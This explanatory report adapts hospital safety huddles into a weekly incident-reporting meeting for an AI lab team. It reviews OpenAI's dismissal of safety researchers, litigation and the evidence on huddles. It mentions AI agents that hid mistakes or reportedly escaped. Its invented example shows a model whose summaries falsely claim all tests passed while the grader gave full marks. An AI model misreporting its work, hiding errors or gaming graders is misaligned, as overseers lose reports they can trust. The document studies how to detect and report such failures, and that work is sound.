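Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press story, gives both sides. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety, and feared that its communications about the dismissals had chilled a culture of open disagreement.

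Forlini's (2026) *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which examined the breach, and says OpenAI gave how he communicated with METR as its reason for dismissing him. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI had been looking for the source of a leak about its model designs, and its security staff found that some of the three dismissed researchers had used disappearing messages with an outside researcher. OpenAI said that it hadn't approved the messaging app but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. All three deny passing confidential information to anyone outside the company.

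Wang's account bears most directly on reporting one's own mistakes. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* quotes Wang as saying that OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes. According to Wang, OpenAI cited her access to that inbox as its reason for firing her, though a spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI promises to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and says the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers' letter described.

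OpenAI hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The evidence that the dispute has discouraged staff from speaking up is also weak. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns, but that is one side's report of private conversations. The dispute is largely about dealings with outsiders, so an engineer could be worried by it and still feel safe telling the team about an open connection.

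Still, the dismissals could discourage people from reporting even if OpenAI was entirely in the right. Understanding AI notes that a company that had retaliated would have every reason to deny it, so the denial can do little to reassure the remaining staff. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Wang warned that employees who raise concerns "could be next, without being told why". Like the Ontario nurse, employees may act on that warning for years without learning whether it was true. At the end of October, Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) reported that twenty House Democrats had asked Sam Altman to protect the company's whistleblowers.

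### Written records and lawsuits

McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms from AI, blames product liability law for much of companies' reluctance to document failures. Plaintiffs in an American lawsuit can demand a company's internal documents, and a frank account of what went wrong and why is the most useful record for their lawyers as well as for engineers. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

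*Third-party compliance reviews* notes that a company may be found negligent if a review shows that it knew of a potential harm and didn't respond appropriately. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on a similar idea. The attorney general accuses the company of "knowingly" developing and testing models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

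The risk of a lawsuit is a strong reason to act on reports, though a company could also take it as a reason for its engineers to write less down. A note from May about models reaching the internet would be most damaging if the tests had then continued unchanged. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That seems sensible, as long as engineers can still write a quick note without asking a lawyer first.

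The deterrent probably works differently in the two fields. A doctor may fear a personal lawsuit, while an engineer is more likely to worry about creating trouble for their employer, or to have heard from the legal department that some things are better discussed aloud than in writing.

### Expecting nothing to happen

People also stop reporting when they think it's pointless. In Archer and colleagues' review, 53 mentions concerned staff who placed little value on reporting, typically because they didn't believe it improved anything. Another 26 concerned a lack of feedback. Feedback was the organisational factor most often mentioned as encouraging reporting, with 29 mentions.

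Hewitt and colleagues compared two divisions of the same hospital that used the same reporting software. In general medicine, individual managers investigated the reports and staff heard little back. Most reports concerned falls and medication errors that had already happened. In obstetrics and neonatology, a team from several professions investigated, and staff received feedback in several ways and could connect particular changes to particular reports. Reports there more often concerned near misses and poor communication. Feedback may explain some of the difference, but the divisions also differed in their training, in how they had introduced the system and in how much litigation influenced them.

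An AI team has an advantage here, at least in principle, because it can often correct a faulty settings template the same afternoon and show everyone the change. But if a team reports that models are on the open internet and then sees the tests continue, it will learn to stop reporting problems.

### What a scripted meeting could change

A scripted meeting would mainly help at the step between noticing an event and recording it. A regular question would help people who forget to report (9 mentions in Archer and colleagues) and people who assume that reporting is somebody else's job (15 mentions). Asking "What did you fix this week?" might also reach the engineer who closed the connection and never thought of it as an incident. Hearing colleagues' examples could give a team a shared sense of what counts as one. Reporting would take less effort if one person took the notes for everybody. If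 each meeting began with what had happened to last week's reports, people could see whether reporting led to anything.

Differences in rank are harder to address. If the team leader asks, a junior engineer has permission to speak but has to answer in front of the leader, so the team would still need an anonymous channel.

The meeting can't protect its notes from being used in court, and it might produce more of them. Archer and colleagues doubt that changes within a single hospital would reassure staff who fear blame and litigation, and they also suggest national policy. An AI company acting alone may likewise be unable to reassure its staff.

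A script cannot stop an executive from punishing someone for reporting a failure, and California's SB 53 protects only some staff, and only when they report serious dangers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a company could release a model in violation of its own safety policy without breaking any law.

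## What happens in a scripted safety meeting, and how would an AI team run one?

Hospital staff often hold safety huddles standing up. The *Daily Huddle Component Kit*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, suggests meeting for ten minutes or less at the start of each workday, or of each major shift on hospital wards. Team members first raise any safety concerns from the day before. One person then goes through the day's patients and points out risks, and the team checks on problems it is already tracking. The leader asks once more whether anyone has something to add, then closes with announcements. A recorder lists items that need follow-up on a board everyone can see, and someone crosses off each item when it's done.

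Hospitals also hold scripted safety meetings for department heads. *Daily Check-In for Safety* (Stockmeier and Clapper, 2011) describes 15-minute morning meetings at five American hospitals and compares them to the daily planning meeting at a nuclear power plant. The agenda covers safety problems from the past 24 hours, problems people expect in the next 24, and progress on earlier ones. With practice, this goes quickly. At the hospital in *The Daily Safety Brief in a Safety Net Hospital*, 25 departments report in an average of 9.5 minutes, or about 23 seconds each.

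Some huddles follow a script. In *Proactive huddles to reduce missed nursing care* (Vexler, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2025), the nurse in charge of each shift read out prompts about unusual events and tasks that nurses often miss. About four nurses took part, and each said what they were doing, what might run late and where they needed help. The nurse in charge filled in a summary at the end. Huddles took about five minutes on average.

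A team could hold a huddle every morning and still learn little about what went wrong the day before. In practice, huddles often leave out the part that matters most for reporting, where staff review recent harm and raise concerns. Lamming, Montague and colleagues (2021), in *Fidelity and the impact of patient safety huddles on teamwork*, observed 66 huddles on 64 English wards and compared them with a nine-point definition. Staff discussed which patients were at risk that day in 95% of the huddles, but reviewed harm since the last huddle in only 35%. In 56%, somebody asked whether anyone had other concerns. Some wards may have had no recent harm to discuss, but asking for concerns takes a few seconds whatever has happened.

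### Postmortems and after-action reviews

Software companies already discuss their failures carefully, so an AI team might wonder why it needs another meeting. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists the events that usually lead to a blameless postmortem, such as lost data or an outage above a certain size. Senior engineers review each draft postmortem before the company shares it widely. The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (2013) describes the after-action review as a discussion of a training event in which soldiers compare the plan with what happened.

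Both go much deeper than a ten-minute meeting can, but both start from an event that people already know about. Nobody will write a postmortem about an open test network if nobody mentions that it was open, so a team can use a huddle to find events that need one.

Google's *Communication and Collaboration in SRE* describes the closest equivalent in software, a weekly meeting of the engineers who keep Google's services running. Its standard agenda includes progress on earlier action items and problems that didn't set off an urgent alert, including some that should have. The meeting lasts 30 to 60 minutes and covers the health of a service, so a model that games its grader wouldn't necessarily come up. A company that already holds such a meeting could add a few questions about model behaviour instead of starting a new meeting.

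### Choices an AI team would have to make

Hospitals huddle daily because their patients and shifts change daily. Google finds weekly meetings about right, because enough material builds up between them and people don't look for excuses to skip them. Daily meetings are hard to sustain even in hospitals. Wahl, Stenmarker and Ros (2022), in *Experience of learning from everyday work in daily safety huddles*, followed a Swedish neonatal unit that planned daily huddles but later cut them to twice a week. Training and evaluation runs can last for days, so a weekly meeting seems a reasonable start for an AI team. But someone who notices a problem at a random moment will wait three and a half days on average for the next meeting, so anything that could still do harm has to go to the person on call straight away.

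A manager can lead the meeting, or the team can take turns. A manager can assign work on the spot, and their attendance shows that the meeting matters. Lamming and colleagues' definition requires the most senior clinician to lead, though this happened in only six of the 66 huddles they observed. AHRQ recommends taking turns so that the huddle still happens when the supervisor is away. In an AI team, taking turns also means that a junior engineer doesn't have to admit a mistake when questioned by the person who decides on promotions. The manager should probably still attend, but speak last.

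An open question lets people raise problems that nobody anticipated. A manager at a Toronto rehabilitation hospital asks each team member "Do you have any safety concerns today?" and has heard about soapy shower floors and drug labels that look dangerously alike, according to UHN, the network that runs the hospital. *Patient safety culture assessment before and after safety huddle implementation* (Moraes, Almeida and Carvalho, 2024) describes a Brazilian hospital that instead used 23 yes-or-no questions on each of 105 days. A general question about safety problems in the past 24 hours got a "yes" on 25 days. More specific questions got a "yes" on 21 days for communication failures, 12 for pressure injuries and eight for medication errors.

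The published totals don't show whether the specific questions brought out events on days when staff answered "no" to the general question. At least one question was wasted, because staff answered "yes" on all 105 days when asked if they could do anything that day to protect patients. They also answered "no" every day when asked about errors in giving blood, but that question is still worth asking because such errors are rare and serious. For an AI team, three named categories and one open question would probably be enough.

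Spoken reports are quick, but people easily lose track of them if nobody writes them down. *Learning from patient safety incidents* (Jacobsen, Ballangrud and Birkeli, 2024) describes a Norwegian recovery ward where staff fill in a form when they discover an event, and somebody reads out the past day's forms each morning. The person who reported the event proposes how serious it was, and the team agrees on a colour to show its severity. Serious events also need a second report in the hospital's system. An AI team could avoid this duplication by having a recorder type each report straight into the company's incident tracker during the meeting.

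The entries should be plain. *Empowering Culture Change and Safety on the Journey to Zero Harm* (Finch, Mason and colleagues, 2025) describes discussion cards from an American veterans' hospital that advise staff to enter only relevant facts, avoid assumptions and leave out personal identifiers. Plain entries might also ease an AI company's worry about lawsuits, since "connection open from 9:00 to 12:00" is less damaging than a guess about who was careless.

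Saying "nothing to report" aloud takes a few seconds and makes people think before they answer. One hospital's rules, described in Relias Media's *Safety Huddles Produce Results If They Are Controlled and Monitored*, require it, and most of the hospitals in Stockmeier and Clapper's article expect every department to check in. People can start saying the phrase automatically, so Stockmeier and Clapper suggest that the leader ask how they know they had no problems. Asking everyone this every week would sound like an accusation, but the chair could probably ask one person a week without causing offense.

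Anonymity is difficult in a small team. The Norwegian ward lets staff leave their forms unsigned, but it employs about 80 nurses. If only two people in a team of eight work on the test network, an unsigned report about its settings has two likely authors. Somebody outside the team could receive the forms, remove identifying details, and hold back reports that aren't urgent for a week or two. The team could also ask for names but keep them confidential. At the veterans' hospital, only the patient safety staff can see who filed a report, and they use the name only to clarify what happened, which they couldn't do with an unsigned form.

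The team also has to decide who can read the entries. Wide access helps other people learn. One Norwegian nurse read the ward's weekly summary emails even on days off. But engineers may say less if they imagine an executive reading their entries. The veterans' hospital shows reports to its top leaders every morning, but it tells staff that it doesn't use them for discipline, and federal law protects the records. AI companies have no obvious equivalent of that law. A reasonable compromise would be for the whole team to see everything and for managers to keep all of it out of performance reviews. The company's safety group would receive serious entries the same day and a monthly summary of the rest without names.

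### An invented team's meeting

The team, script and events in this example are invented. The team's eight members train and evaluate coding models, and they meet for ten minutes every Monday. A different member chairs each week, and another types the entries on a shared screen.

| Minute | What the chair reads out |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | "This is the safety round. We want to know what happened, not whose fault it was, and we'll solve things afterwards. If anything is dangerous right now, say it first. If you'd rather not say something here, use the form." |
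| 0:30 | "Here are last week's reports. Owners, what has changed? If nothing has, please say so. Then I'll read out what came in through the form." |
| 2:30 | "Now everyone in turn. Since last Monday, did anything cause harm or cross one of our limits? Did anything nearly go wrong, including anything you put right yourself? Did a model do something we didn't intend? Is anything else bothering you? If not, please say 'nothing to report'." |
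| 7:30 | "What are we running this week that could go wrong? Which tests are supposed to be offline, and who has checked that they are?" |
| 9:00 | "Let's read back the new entries. Does each one have an owner and a level? Thank you. The safety round is over." |

The round of questions gives each person a little under 40 seconds. The chair answers every report with "Thank you. Is it still going on?" This adapts Stockmeier and Clapper's advice that leaders should first say thank you when they hear of a mistake. The chair also picks one person who had nothing to report and asks, "What did you look at that would have shown you a problem?" The closing sentence follows the advice of Rakover, a researcher at the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, to signal clearly that the huddle has ended.

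The team uses three levels of severity. At level 3, it stops the related work and tells the company's safety group that day. It fixes level 2 problems before the next run of the same kind, and level 1 problems when there is time.

At this Monday's meeting, an engineer reports that a training run restarted after a crash without its command monitor. When the problem was found on Thursday, the engineer told the person on call and they switched the monitor back on, but neither wrote it down. A second engineer starts to say "nothing to report", then remembers replacing a wrong database key in a settings file. A researcher has noticed some odd claims in a model's work summaries and isn't sure they count, but the recorder writes them down.

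| Type | Entry | Level | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | "Training run restarted at 02:00 Thursday without the command monitor. Found at 08:00. Our rule is no run without it. Commands from those six hours not yet reviewed." | 3 | Engineer who maintains the restart program |
| Near miss | "Settings for Friday's evaluation held the key to the live customer database, not the test copy. Replaced before the run. Source of the key unknown." | 2 | Engineer who found the key |
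| Model failure | "Model's summaries state that all tests passed when it ran only some. Seen in 5 of 40 transcripts. Grader gave full marks." | 1 | Researcher who builds the graders |

At the next meeting, the owner of the first entry says that the six hours of commands contained nothing harmful. The restart program had never switched the monitor on, and two earlier runs had also restarted without it. The program now does not start a run unless the monitor is on. The team agrees to write a blameless postmortem because nobody had noticed the problem in the two earlier runs.

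The database key came from a template that four other teams use. The company's security staff have cancelled the key, and one of the four teams found it in a test they were about to start. Nobody would have traced or cancelled the key if the engineer had fixed the file without reporting the problem.

The model failure has no fix yet. Its owner searched 600 transcripts and found that 48 of them (8%) contained false claims about tests, so the team raises the failure to level 2. The owner promises a new grader by Thursday and will report next Monday on whether it worked.

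All three updates fit into two minutes. The meeting's main demand on the team is the work behind them, which took several people a few days.

### How the meetings decay

Some huddles become rote. Staff at the Swedish neonatal unit told Wahl and colleagues that the format had become more important than the content and that the same things kept coming up. In an AI team, this would look like eight people saying "nothing to report" in under a minute, every week. The Swedish huddles became livelier when leaders introduced a different topic to focus on. The unit also asked staff to discuss what had gone well, which many found difficult, so its choice of questions may have caused some of the boredom.

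Other huddles drift into status updates. At the Swedish unit, conversation turned to working hours and breaks. In an AI team it would more likely turn to benchmark scores and the queue for computing time. An observer could recognize the drift when people tell the manager how much they have finished and the recorder has nothing to type. Stockmeier and Clapper list keeping the meeting focused on safety among the three main difficulties at their hospitals, and they expect the leader to interrupt when people go off topic.

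When people settle a problem aloud, it can go unrecorded, and this is harder to spot because the meeting seems to be working well. Somebody mentions that a monitor was off, a colleague says "I fixed that on Friday", and everyone moves on. The Ontario nurses also fixed problems and forgot them, but here it happens in front of the team. An observer who took notes and later compared them with the tracker would find events missing from it. Rakover advises teams to identify problems in the huddle and solve them later. Forbidding a ten-second answer seems too strict, but the recorder should write the entry first.

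A lack of feedback probably does the most damage. The Joint Commission (2023), which accredits American hospitals, warns that staff lose trust if leaders don't follow up on what they raise. One Swedish nurse complained that feedback often stayed in the small group while the problem continued. In a meeting, the signs would be that the chair skips last week's reports, or that the same entry comes up for a month with no change. People would then report less, and a manager who looked only at the number of entries might think the team had become safer.

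Teams can misjudge their own meetings. In Lamming and colleagues' study, 75 wards reported on their own checklists that they had established huddles, but observers could confirm only 64. An AI team could invite someone from another team to sit in every couple of months, with a copy of the script and access to the tracker.

### When AI agents do much of the work

Suppose the invented team's agents carry out 2,000 tasks a week, and nobody watches most of them. When the chair asks whether a model did something unintended, people will answer honestly but with little evidence. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that AI failures can come to seem normal in everyday work before anyone recognises them as hazards. They recommend recording every action a system takes, including the evidence it used and the rule that allowed the action. The paper is a perspective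 piece with no new data, but the team would need some record of the unwatched tasks to discuss them in the meeting.

Before each meeting, a program could search the agents' logs for network connections from tests meant to run offline, changes to permissions, edits to a grader's files and actions that a monitor blocked. One team member would read the results and report them in the round like anything else. The program would find only the kinds of events it was written to search for, so the same person should also read the logs of a few remaining tasks, chosen at random.

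If 1% of those remaining tasks contain a problem that a reader would recognise, a random sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^20). Over 12 weekly samples, the chance rises to 91%. For a problem that occurs in one task out of 10,000, the 12-week chance is only about 2%. Reading at random therefore works reasonably well only for finding common problems.

The team's software could also ask each agent, at the end of a task, whether it had worked around a restriction, whether anything in its surroundings looked wrong, and whether its summary included anything it hadn't checked. Nobody appears to have published a test of such self-reports as part of a team's safety meeting. Any "yes" would be worth following up, but a "no" would be weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong, since some of the first cases that OpenAI published under its new framework involved models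 that hid their mistakes. The team could compare a sample of answers with the logs and record any false answer as a separate model failure.

Penalising agents during training for admitting failures would be risky, as Google found when it accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning. The agents could learn to report fewer failures while still failing just as often.

Two thousand agents could also give more answers than a ten-minute meeting can cover. Software could group the duplicates, but a person should choose which answers to bring to the meeting. Each entry should also have a person responsible for it, because somebody has to be able to stop a run and explain the next Monday what they did about the entry.

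## Do short safety meetings increase reporting?

Nobody knows yet whether safety huddles lead hospital staff to report more. Many hospitals have tried them, and staff often say afterwards that safety has improved, but few researchers have counted the reports. In two small tests of an American programme based on huddles, reports more than doubled in one and fell slightly in the other. A randomised trial of the same programme in 20 nursing units was due to finish in 2025, but the researchers don't appear to have published the main results.

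Studies of huddles measure reports filed, survey answers about speaking up and safety culture, or harm to patients. These outcomes don't always change together. Suppose a nurse mentions in a new huddle that two beds have faulty rails, and a technician repairs them. Fewer patients may fall, and the nurse may say in the next survey that it's easy to speak up on the ward. But if nobody files a report about the rails, the number of reports stays the same.

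### What staff say after months of huddles

The Huddle Up for Safer Healthcare (HUSH) project tried to introduce daily huddles on 92 wards in five English hospitals. Lamming and colleagues surveyed ward staff before and after, collecting 1,477 and 1,373 responses respectively. Average scores rose on 26 of 27 questions about teamwork and safety.

The gains were small. On a five-point scale, agreement that the ward's culture makes it easy to learn from other people's errors rose from 3.67 to 3.92, the largest increase. The second-largest was in agreement that "briefings are common", which is hard to count as a benefit because the wards had just started holding one every day. Agreement that colleagues encourage people to report safety concerns rose from 4.35 to 4.47. Doctors were the only group whose overall rating of their ward's safety did not improve.

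HUSH had no comparison wards, and the people who answered the second survey weren't necessarily those who had answered the first. The researchers didn't record how many survey forms they handed out. If the most disillusioned nurses had left or ignored the second survey, the average would have risen without anyone changing their mind.

HUSH is more useful as evidence on fidelity, the degree to which staff carry out a routine as designed. On wards where observers confirmed regular huddles, the huddles met an average of 4.9 of the nine points in the project's own definition, with wards ranging from three to eight. The definition called for a chart of the ward's progress, but observers never saw anyone review one. Most of the huddles also left out recent harm, so they were hardly reporting routines. Even if the project had counted incident reports and found no change, that would have been weak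 evidence about the effect of asking for reports every day.

Lee, Dahinten and colleagues (2023), in *A Safety Huddle Intervention in In-Patient Surgical Units*, asked more directly about speaking up. Four surgical units at a hospital in Seoul held daily huddles for 12 weeks, after workshops on psychological safety and teamwork for nurses and managers. The 89 nurses who answered surveys both before and after rated themselves significantly higher afterwards on making suggestions and on speaking up honestly about serious problems. They also rated the "speaking-up climate", or how easy the people around them make it to raise a concern, slightly higher, but not significantly so in statistical terms.

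The nurses may have become more willing to speak up, even though their units hadn't changed much. They may also have rated themselves more generously because they had just attended workshops that encouraged speaking up. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It had no control group, and the managers of all four units had volunteered. In written comments, two nurses said that less experienced colleagues now felt more able to speak up to senior ones, which would be a real change in a hospital where seniority counts for a lot. Lee and colleagues had no incident reports to compare with the nurses' answers, and they recommend using such reports in future studies.

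The Swedish neonatal unit whose huddles became stale is the least encouraging case. Wahl and colleagues gave its staff the same survey four times between October 2018 and December 2020, and received 34 to 41 responses each time. The answers hardly changed. The statement closest to reporting, "I point out when I think something is about to go wrong", had a median score of 4 out of 5 when the huddles began, 5 in the next two surveys and 4 in the last.

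That final drop was statistically significant, but the survey had 11 statements, so one such result could be due to chance. The unit had also temporarily lost one of its two managers and worked through most of the first year of the pandemic. Still, the scores are what one would expect if the huddles had encouraged people for a year and then stopped making a difference.

### Better surveys with fewer reports

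Opinions of safety can improve while reporting declines. Moraes and colleagues surveyed 176 staff at a 119-bed Brazilian hospital before and after five months of huddles. The share who gave patient safety the highest rating rose from 24% to 44%. In the culture survey, scores improved most on whether the hospital responds to errors without punishing people. Yet the number of staff who said they had reported at least one adverse event fell from 56 to 35.

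In the same survey, staff gave higher ratings than before for how often events get reported in general, even though fewer of them said they had reported anything themselves.

Moraes and colleagues cite other research that attributes low reporting to punitive cultures, but fear of punishment seems to have eased in their own survey. The huddles may have prevented some adverse events, leaving fewer to report. Staff may also have seen no need to fill in a form about a problem they had already mentioned in front of 18 colleagues. The study can't distinguish between these two possibilities because it had no estimate of how many events occurred that was independent of staff reports.

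### Harm to patients

Some hospitals hold a huddle after a patient falls, to work out why it happened and how to prevent another fall. Jones, Crowe and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of post-fall huddles on repeat fall rates*, followed 16 small rural hospitals in the central United States for two years. The hospitals recorded 347 falls by 308 patients, and staff held huddles after 223 of them. The share of falls followed by a huddle ranged from 29% to 96% across the hospitals. Hospitals with a larger share had fewer repeat falls.

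This correlation is based on only 39 repeat falls (347 falls among 308 patients), an average of between two and three per hospital. Huddles may not be the cause, since a well-run hospital might both hold more of them and take better care of patients in other ways.

A hospital's repeat fall rate depends on reporting, so it looks lower than it is when a nurse doesn't report a patient's second fall. Post-fall huddles can't correct this because, like blameless postmortems, they start only after somebody has reported an event.

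Staff who had taken part in these huddles also had more positive views of safety culture than colleagues who hadn't. For example, 91% said their manager gave them opportunities to discuss the unit's performance after a fall, compared with 78% of the others. This difference follows almost by definition, since a post-fall huddle is such an opportunity. Managers who hold huddles may also be better managers in general.

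Larger improvements usually come from programmes that change several things at once. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Reducing Serious Safety Events* describes a hospital where the rate of serious safety events fell from 1.6 per 10,000 patient-days to zero (a patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day). Staff documented about seven huddles a month. But the hospital introduced its changes one after another from July 2023, and eight people also joined its safety coach programme, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the huddles.

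### How the SAFE Loop works

The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop is the hospital programme that most resembles a reporting routine for an AI team. Researchers at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles designed it to overcome the uncertainty, fear of blame and lack of feedback that keep nurses from reporting. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked on a unit for patients with stroke and other neurological conditions.

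1. Members of the programme's team visited the nurses' huddles and asked which medication problems worried them.
2. The unit's leaders chose one problem as the "target event". Their first idea was difficulty using the drug-dispensing machine safely, which turned out to cover too much. They narrowed it to errors at the machine that involved the wrong drug or the wrong patient.
3. The nurses took an online course of 15 to 20 minutes. It taught them to emphasise near misses and to describe what had contributed to an event, such as noise, broken equipment or a confusing procedure.
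4. For three months, the team returned to the huddles to remind nurses to report the target event and thank them for their reports.
5. A "champion", usually a clinician, looked for causes in the reports. The champion and two researchers also interviewed nurses for 10 to 15 minutes each, spoke to other staff and looked up what other hospitals had learned.
6. The unit's leaders chose what to fix, and every nurse received a two-page summary by email. The leaders put a "quiet zone" sign on the machine and stopped putting non-urgent calls through to nurses during the morning medication round.

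The hospital already held huddles at the 7 am and 7 pm shift changes, and the SAFE Loop adds to them. Tests of it therefore can't show what would happen if a unit with no huddles started holding them. The SAFE Loop is more relevant to an AI team that already meets regularly and is thinking of adding a few safety questions.

It also takes much more work than a ten-minute round of questions. Seferian and colleagues call it resource-intensive and suggest that a hospital use it for only a few safety problems a year.

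### Two tests with opposite results

The first test took place in early 2019 on two units with 181 nurses between them. The units filed an average of four incident reports a week before the test and ten a week over the seven weeks that the researchers measured. The share of reports about near misses rose from 6.25% to 47%.

Near-miss reports therefore rose from about one a month to almost five a week, which accounts for about three-quarters of the overall increase. Nurses had evidently been seeing near misses but not reporting them until somebody asked. Positive answers on a safety culture survey also rose slightly, from 91% to 94% on one unit and from 75% to 79% on the other.

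The increase looks too large to be chance, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose units with engaged staff and an interested leader. The hospital's chief patient safety officer oversaw the test, and the safety team discussed the reports with staff every week. Seven weeks is also too short to show whether nurses would keep reporting after the visits ended.

The second test used the full programme on the neurological unit in 2022. Nurses there filed 48 medication-related reports in the six months before the test and 41 during the six-month test. Reports about the dispensing machine fell from 18 to 8, even though the nurses had just been asked to file them.

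With numbers this small, the fall from 48 to 41 could easily be due to chance. The drop in machine-related reports is less likely to be due to chance, but it could be. A reorganisation more than doubled the number of full-time nurses on the unit during the wider pilot, so the number of reports per nurse may have fallen further.

The share of near misses rose during this test only under a broader definition than the first test had used. Seferian and colleagues found that near misses made up 79% of the reports with a severity score before the test and 83% during it, but these figures included errors that had reached a patient without causing harm. Under the first test's definition, which left those errors out, the share fell from 10 of 28 reports to 8 of 30.

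Nurses' survey answers showed more confidence about when and how to report, with positive answers rising from 70.5% to 82.7%, but their answers about communication and blame became slightly worse. They said writing a report took 15.5 minutes, up from 10, perhaps because the course had taught them to write better ones.

The prompting may have reduced reporting because the interviews gave nurses another way to share what they knew. The investigation found 21 factors that contributed to errors at the machine. Seventeen came only from interviews, one only from an incident report and three from both. The most commonly discussed factor was interruptions, which were so frequent that nurses saw them as part of the job. Seferian and colleagues suspect that nurses found it easier to tell a neutral visitor about a problem than to put it in a report that their supervisor would read.

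If that is right, the hospital learned more while its count of reports went down. Recording spoken reports during the meeting would prevent some of that drop. An AI team could also try the interviews. In a short private conversation with someone from another team, an engineer might mention things they wouldn't say in front of seven colleagues. Nurses in Los Angeles were generally eager to talk and became more engaged in groups of two or three, so the interviews don't have to be one-to-one.

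### The randomised trial

*Comparing the Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Berdahl, Henreid and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan for a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole teams to a new routine or to usual practice. The trial covers 1,980 nurses in 20 nursing units at the Los Angeles hospital. Ten units use the SAFE Loop for six months, each with its own target event, and the other ten continue their usual practice.

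The two main outcomes are how many times nurses report the target event per 1,000 patient-days and how many contributing factors each report describes. The researchers also survey nurses' attitudes to reporting and use records from 1,520 hospital stays to measure how often target events occur. Nurses search these records, without knowing which units had the programme, for clues to possible errors, such as an antidote, a dangerously low blood sugar reading or a drug stopped abruptly. Physicians then decide whether an error took place. The researchers hope the programme will increase reports of target events and reduce how often the events occur.

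No other huddle study described here measures both the reports filed and the errors found in records. If the units file more reports while the records show no more errors than before, nurses are probably reporting a larger share of what goes wrong, which a count of reports alone can't show.

The trial may still miss a modest effect. The hospital's baseline was 2.26 reports per 1,000 patient-days. The smallest increase the trial could reliably detect is between 35% and 82%, depending on how much the units differ and whether results change between the trial's two waves. If the programme raised reporting by 20%, the result would probably be inconclusive, even though many safety managers would welcome an increase of that size.

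The count from patient records has a similar problem. The 1,520 stays are divided between two groups of units and two periods, so each group has 380 stays per period. The hospital admits about 55,000 patients a year, or roughly 230 a month for each of the 20 units. If a target event happens once a month on each unit, 380 stays would include only one or two events. The trial could therefore show a clear change in harm only if the units chose much more common events. Berdahl and colleagues say the effect on errors is hard to predict because each unit picks its own target and remedy.

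According to a copy of the trial's registry entry, *Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, the researchers expected to finish collecting data on the main outcomes in July 2024 and to complete the study a year later. The hospital last updated the entry in November 2023, and its status is now "unknown". The most recent publication appears to be the journal version of the pilot paper, *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* by Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2026), which covers the early tests. The researchers have a lot of patient records to review, so the delay is little evidence of what the trial found.

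### Teaching people to report

Some of the clearest increases in reporting come from programmes that teach people to report. *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety* describes a controlled study of a patient safety course for residents, who are doctors in specialist training. Residents at the hospital that ran the course filed 19 reports in the eight months before it began and 44 in the eight months after. Reporting stayed at the higher level for another eight months. A control group's questionnaire answers did not change.

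The number of residents who said they had reported something did not rise significantly, so the course may mainly have led residents who already filed reports to file more. Reports also increased among residents at the hospital who hadn't taken the course. The participants may have influenced their colleagues, or something else at the hospital could have changed.

In another project, *A Quality Improvement Initiative to Improve Patient Safety Event Reporting by Residents*, monthly reports rose from 15 to 29 after four months of interventions and stayed higher for nine months after the last one. The project had no control group. The systematic review *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents* mentions two regional hospitals in Australia where reporting rose after managers introduced education, more ways to report, better feedback and a new way of handling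 reports.

Many huddle programmes also include teaching, which makes it hard to tell how much the huddles themselves increase reporting. The nurses in Seoul attended workshops, and those in the second SAFE Loop test took a course. The American veterans' hospital used its huddle discussion cards to teach staff how to write a report, so any increase there could come from the lesson rather than the meeting. This may not matter much to a company that only wants more reports, but if most of the benefit comes from the teaching, an hour of training with good examples might achieve as much as a year of weekly meetings.

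### How good is the evidence?

Most of the studies compare the same group before and after the intervention. None of the seven huddle tests in the table assigned anyone to a control group, and only the two SAFE Loop tests counted the reports staff filed.

| Study | Reports filed | Survey answers | Harm to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamming and colleagues, England | Not reported | Small improvements on most questions | Not reported |
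| Lee and colleagues, South Korea | Not measured | Self-rated speaking up rose; no significant change in climate | Not measured |
| Moraes and colleagues, Brazil | Fewer staff said they had reported an event | Mostly improved | Not reported |
| Wahl and colleagues, Sweden | Not reported | Mostly unchanged | Not reported |
| Jones and colleagues, United States | Not compared | More positive among huddle participants | Fewer repeat falls where huddles were more common |
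| Seferian and colleagues, first test | Rose from 4 to 10 a week | Slightly improved | Not reported |
| Seferian and colleagues, second test | Fell from 48 to 41 in six months | Mixed | Not reported |

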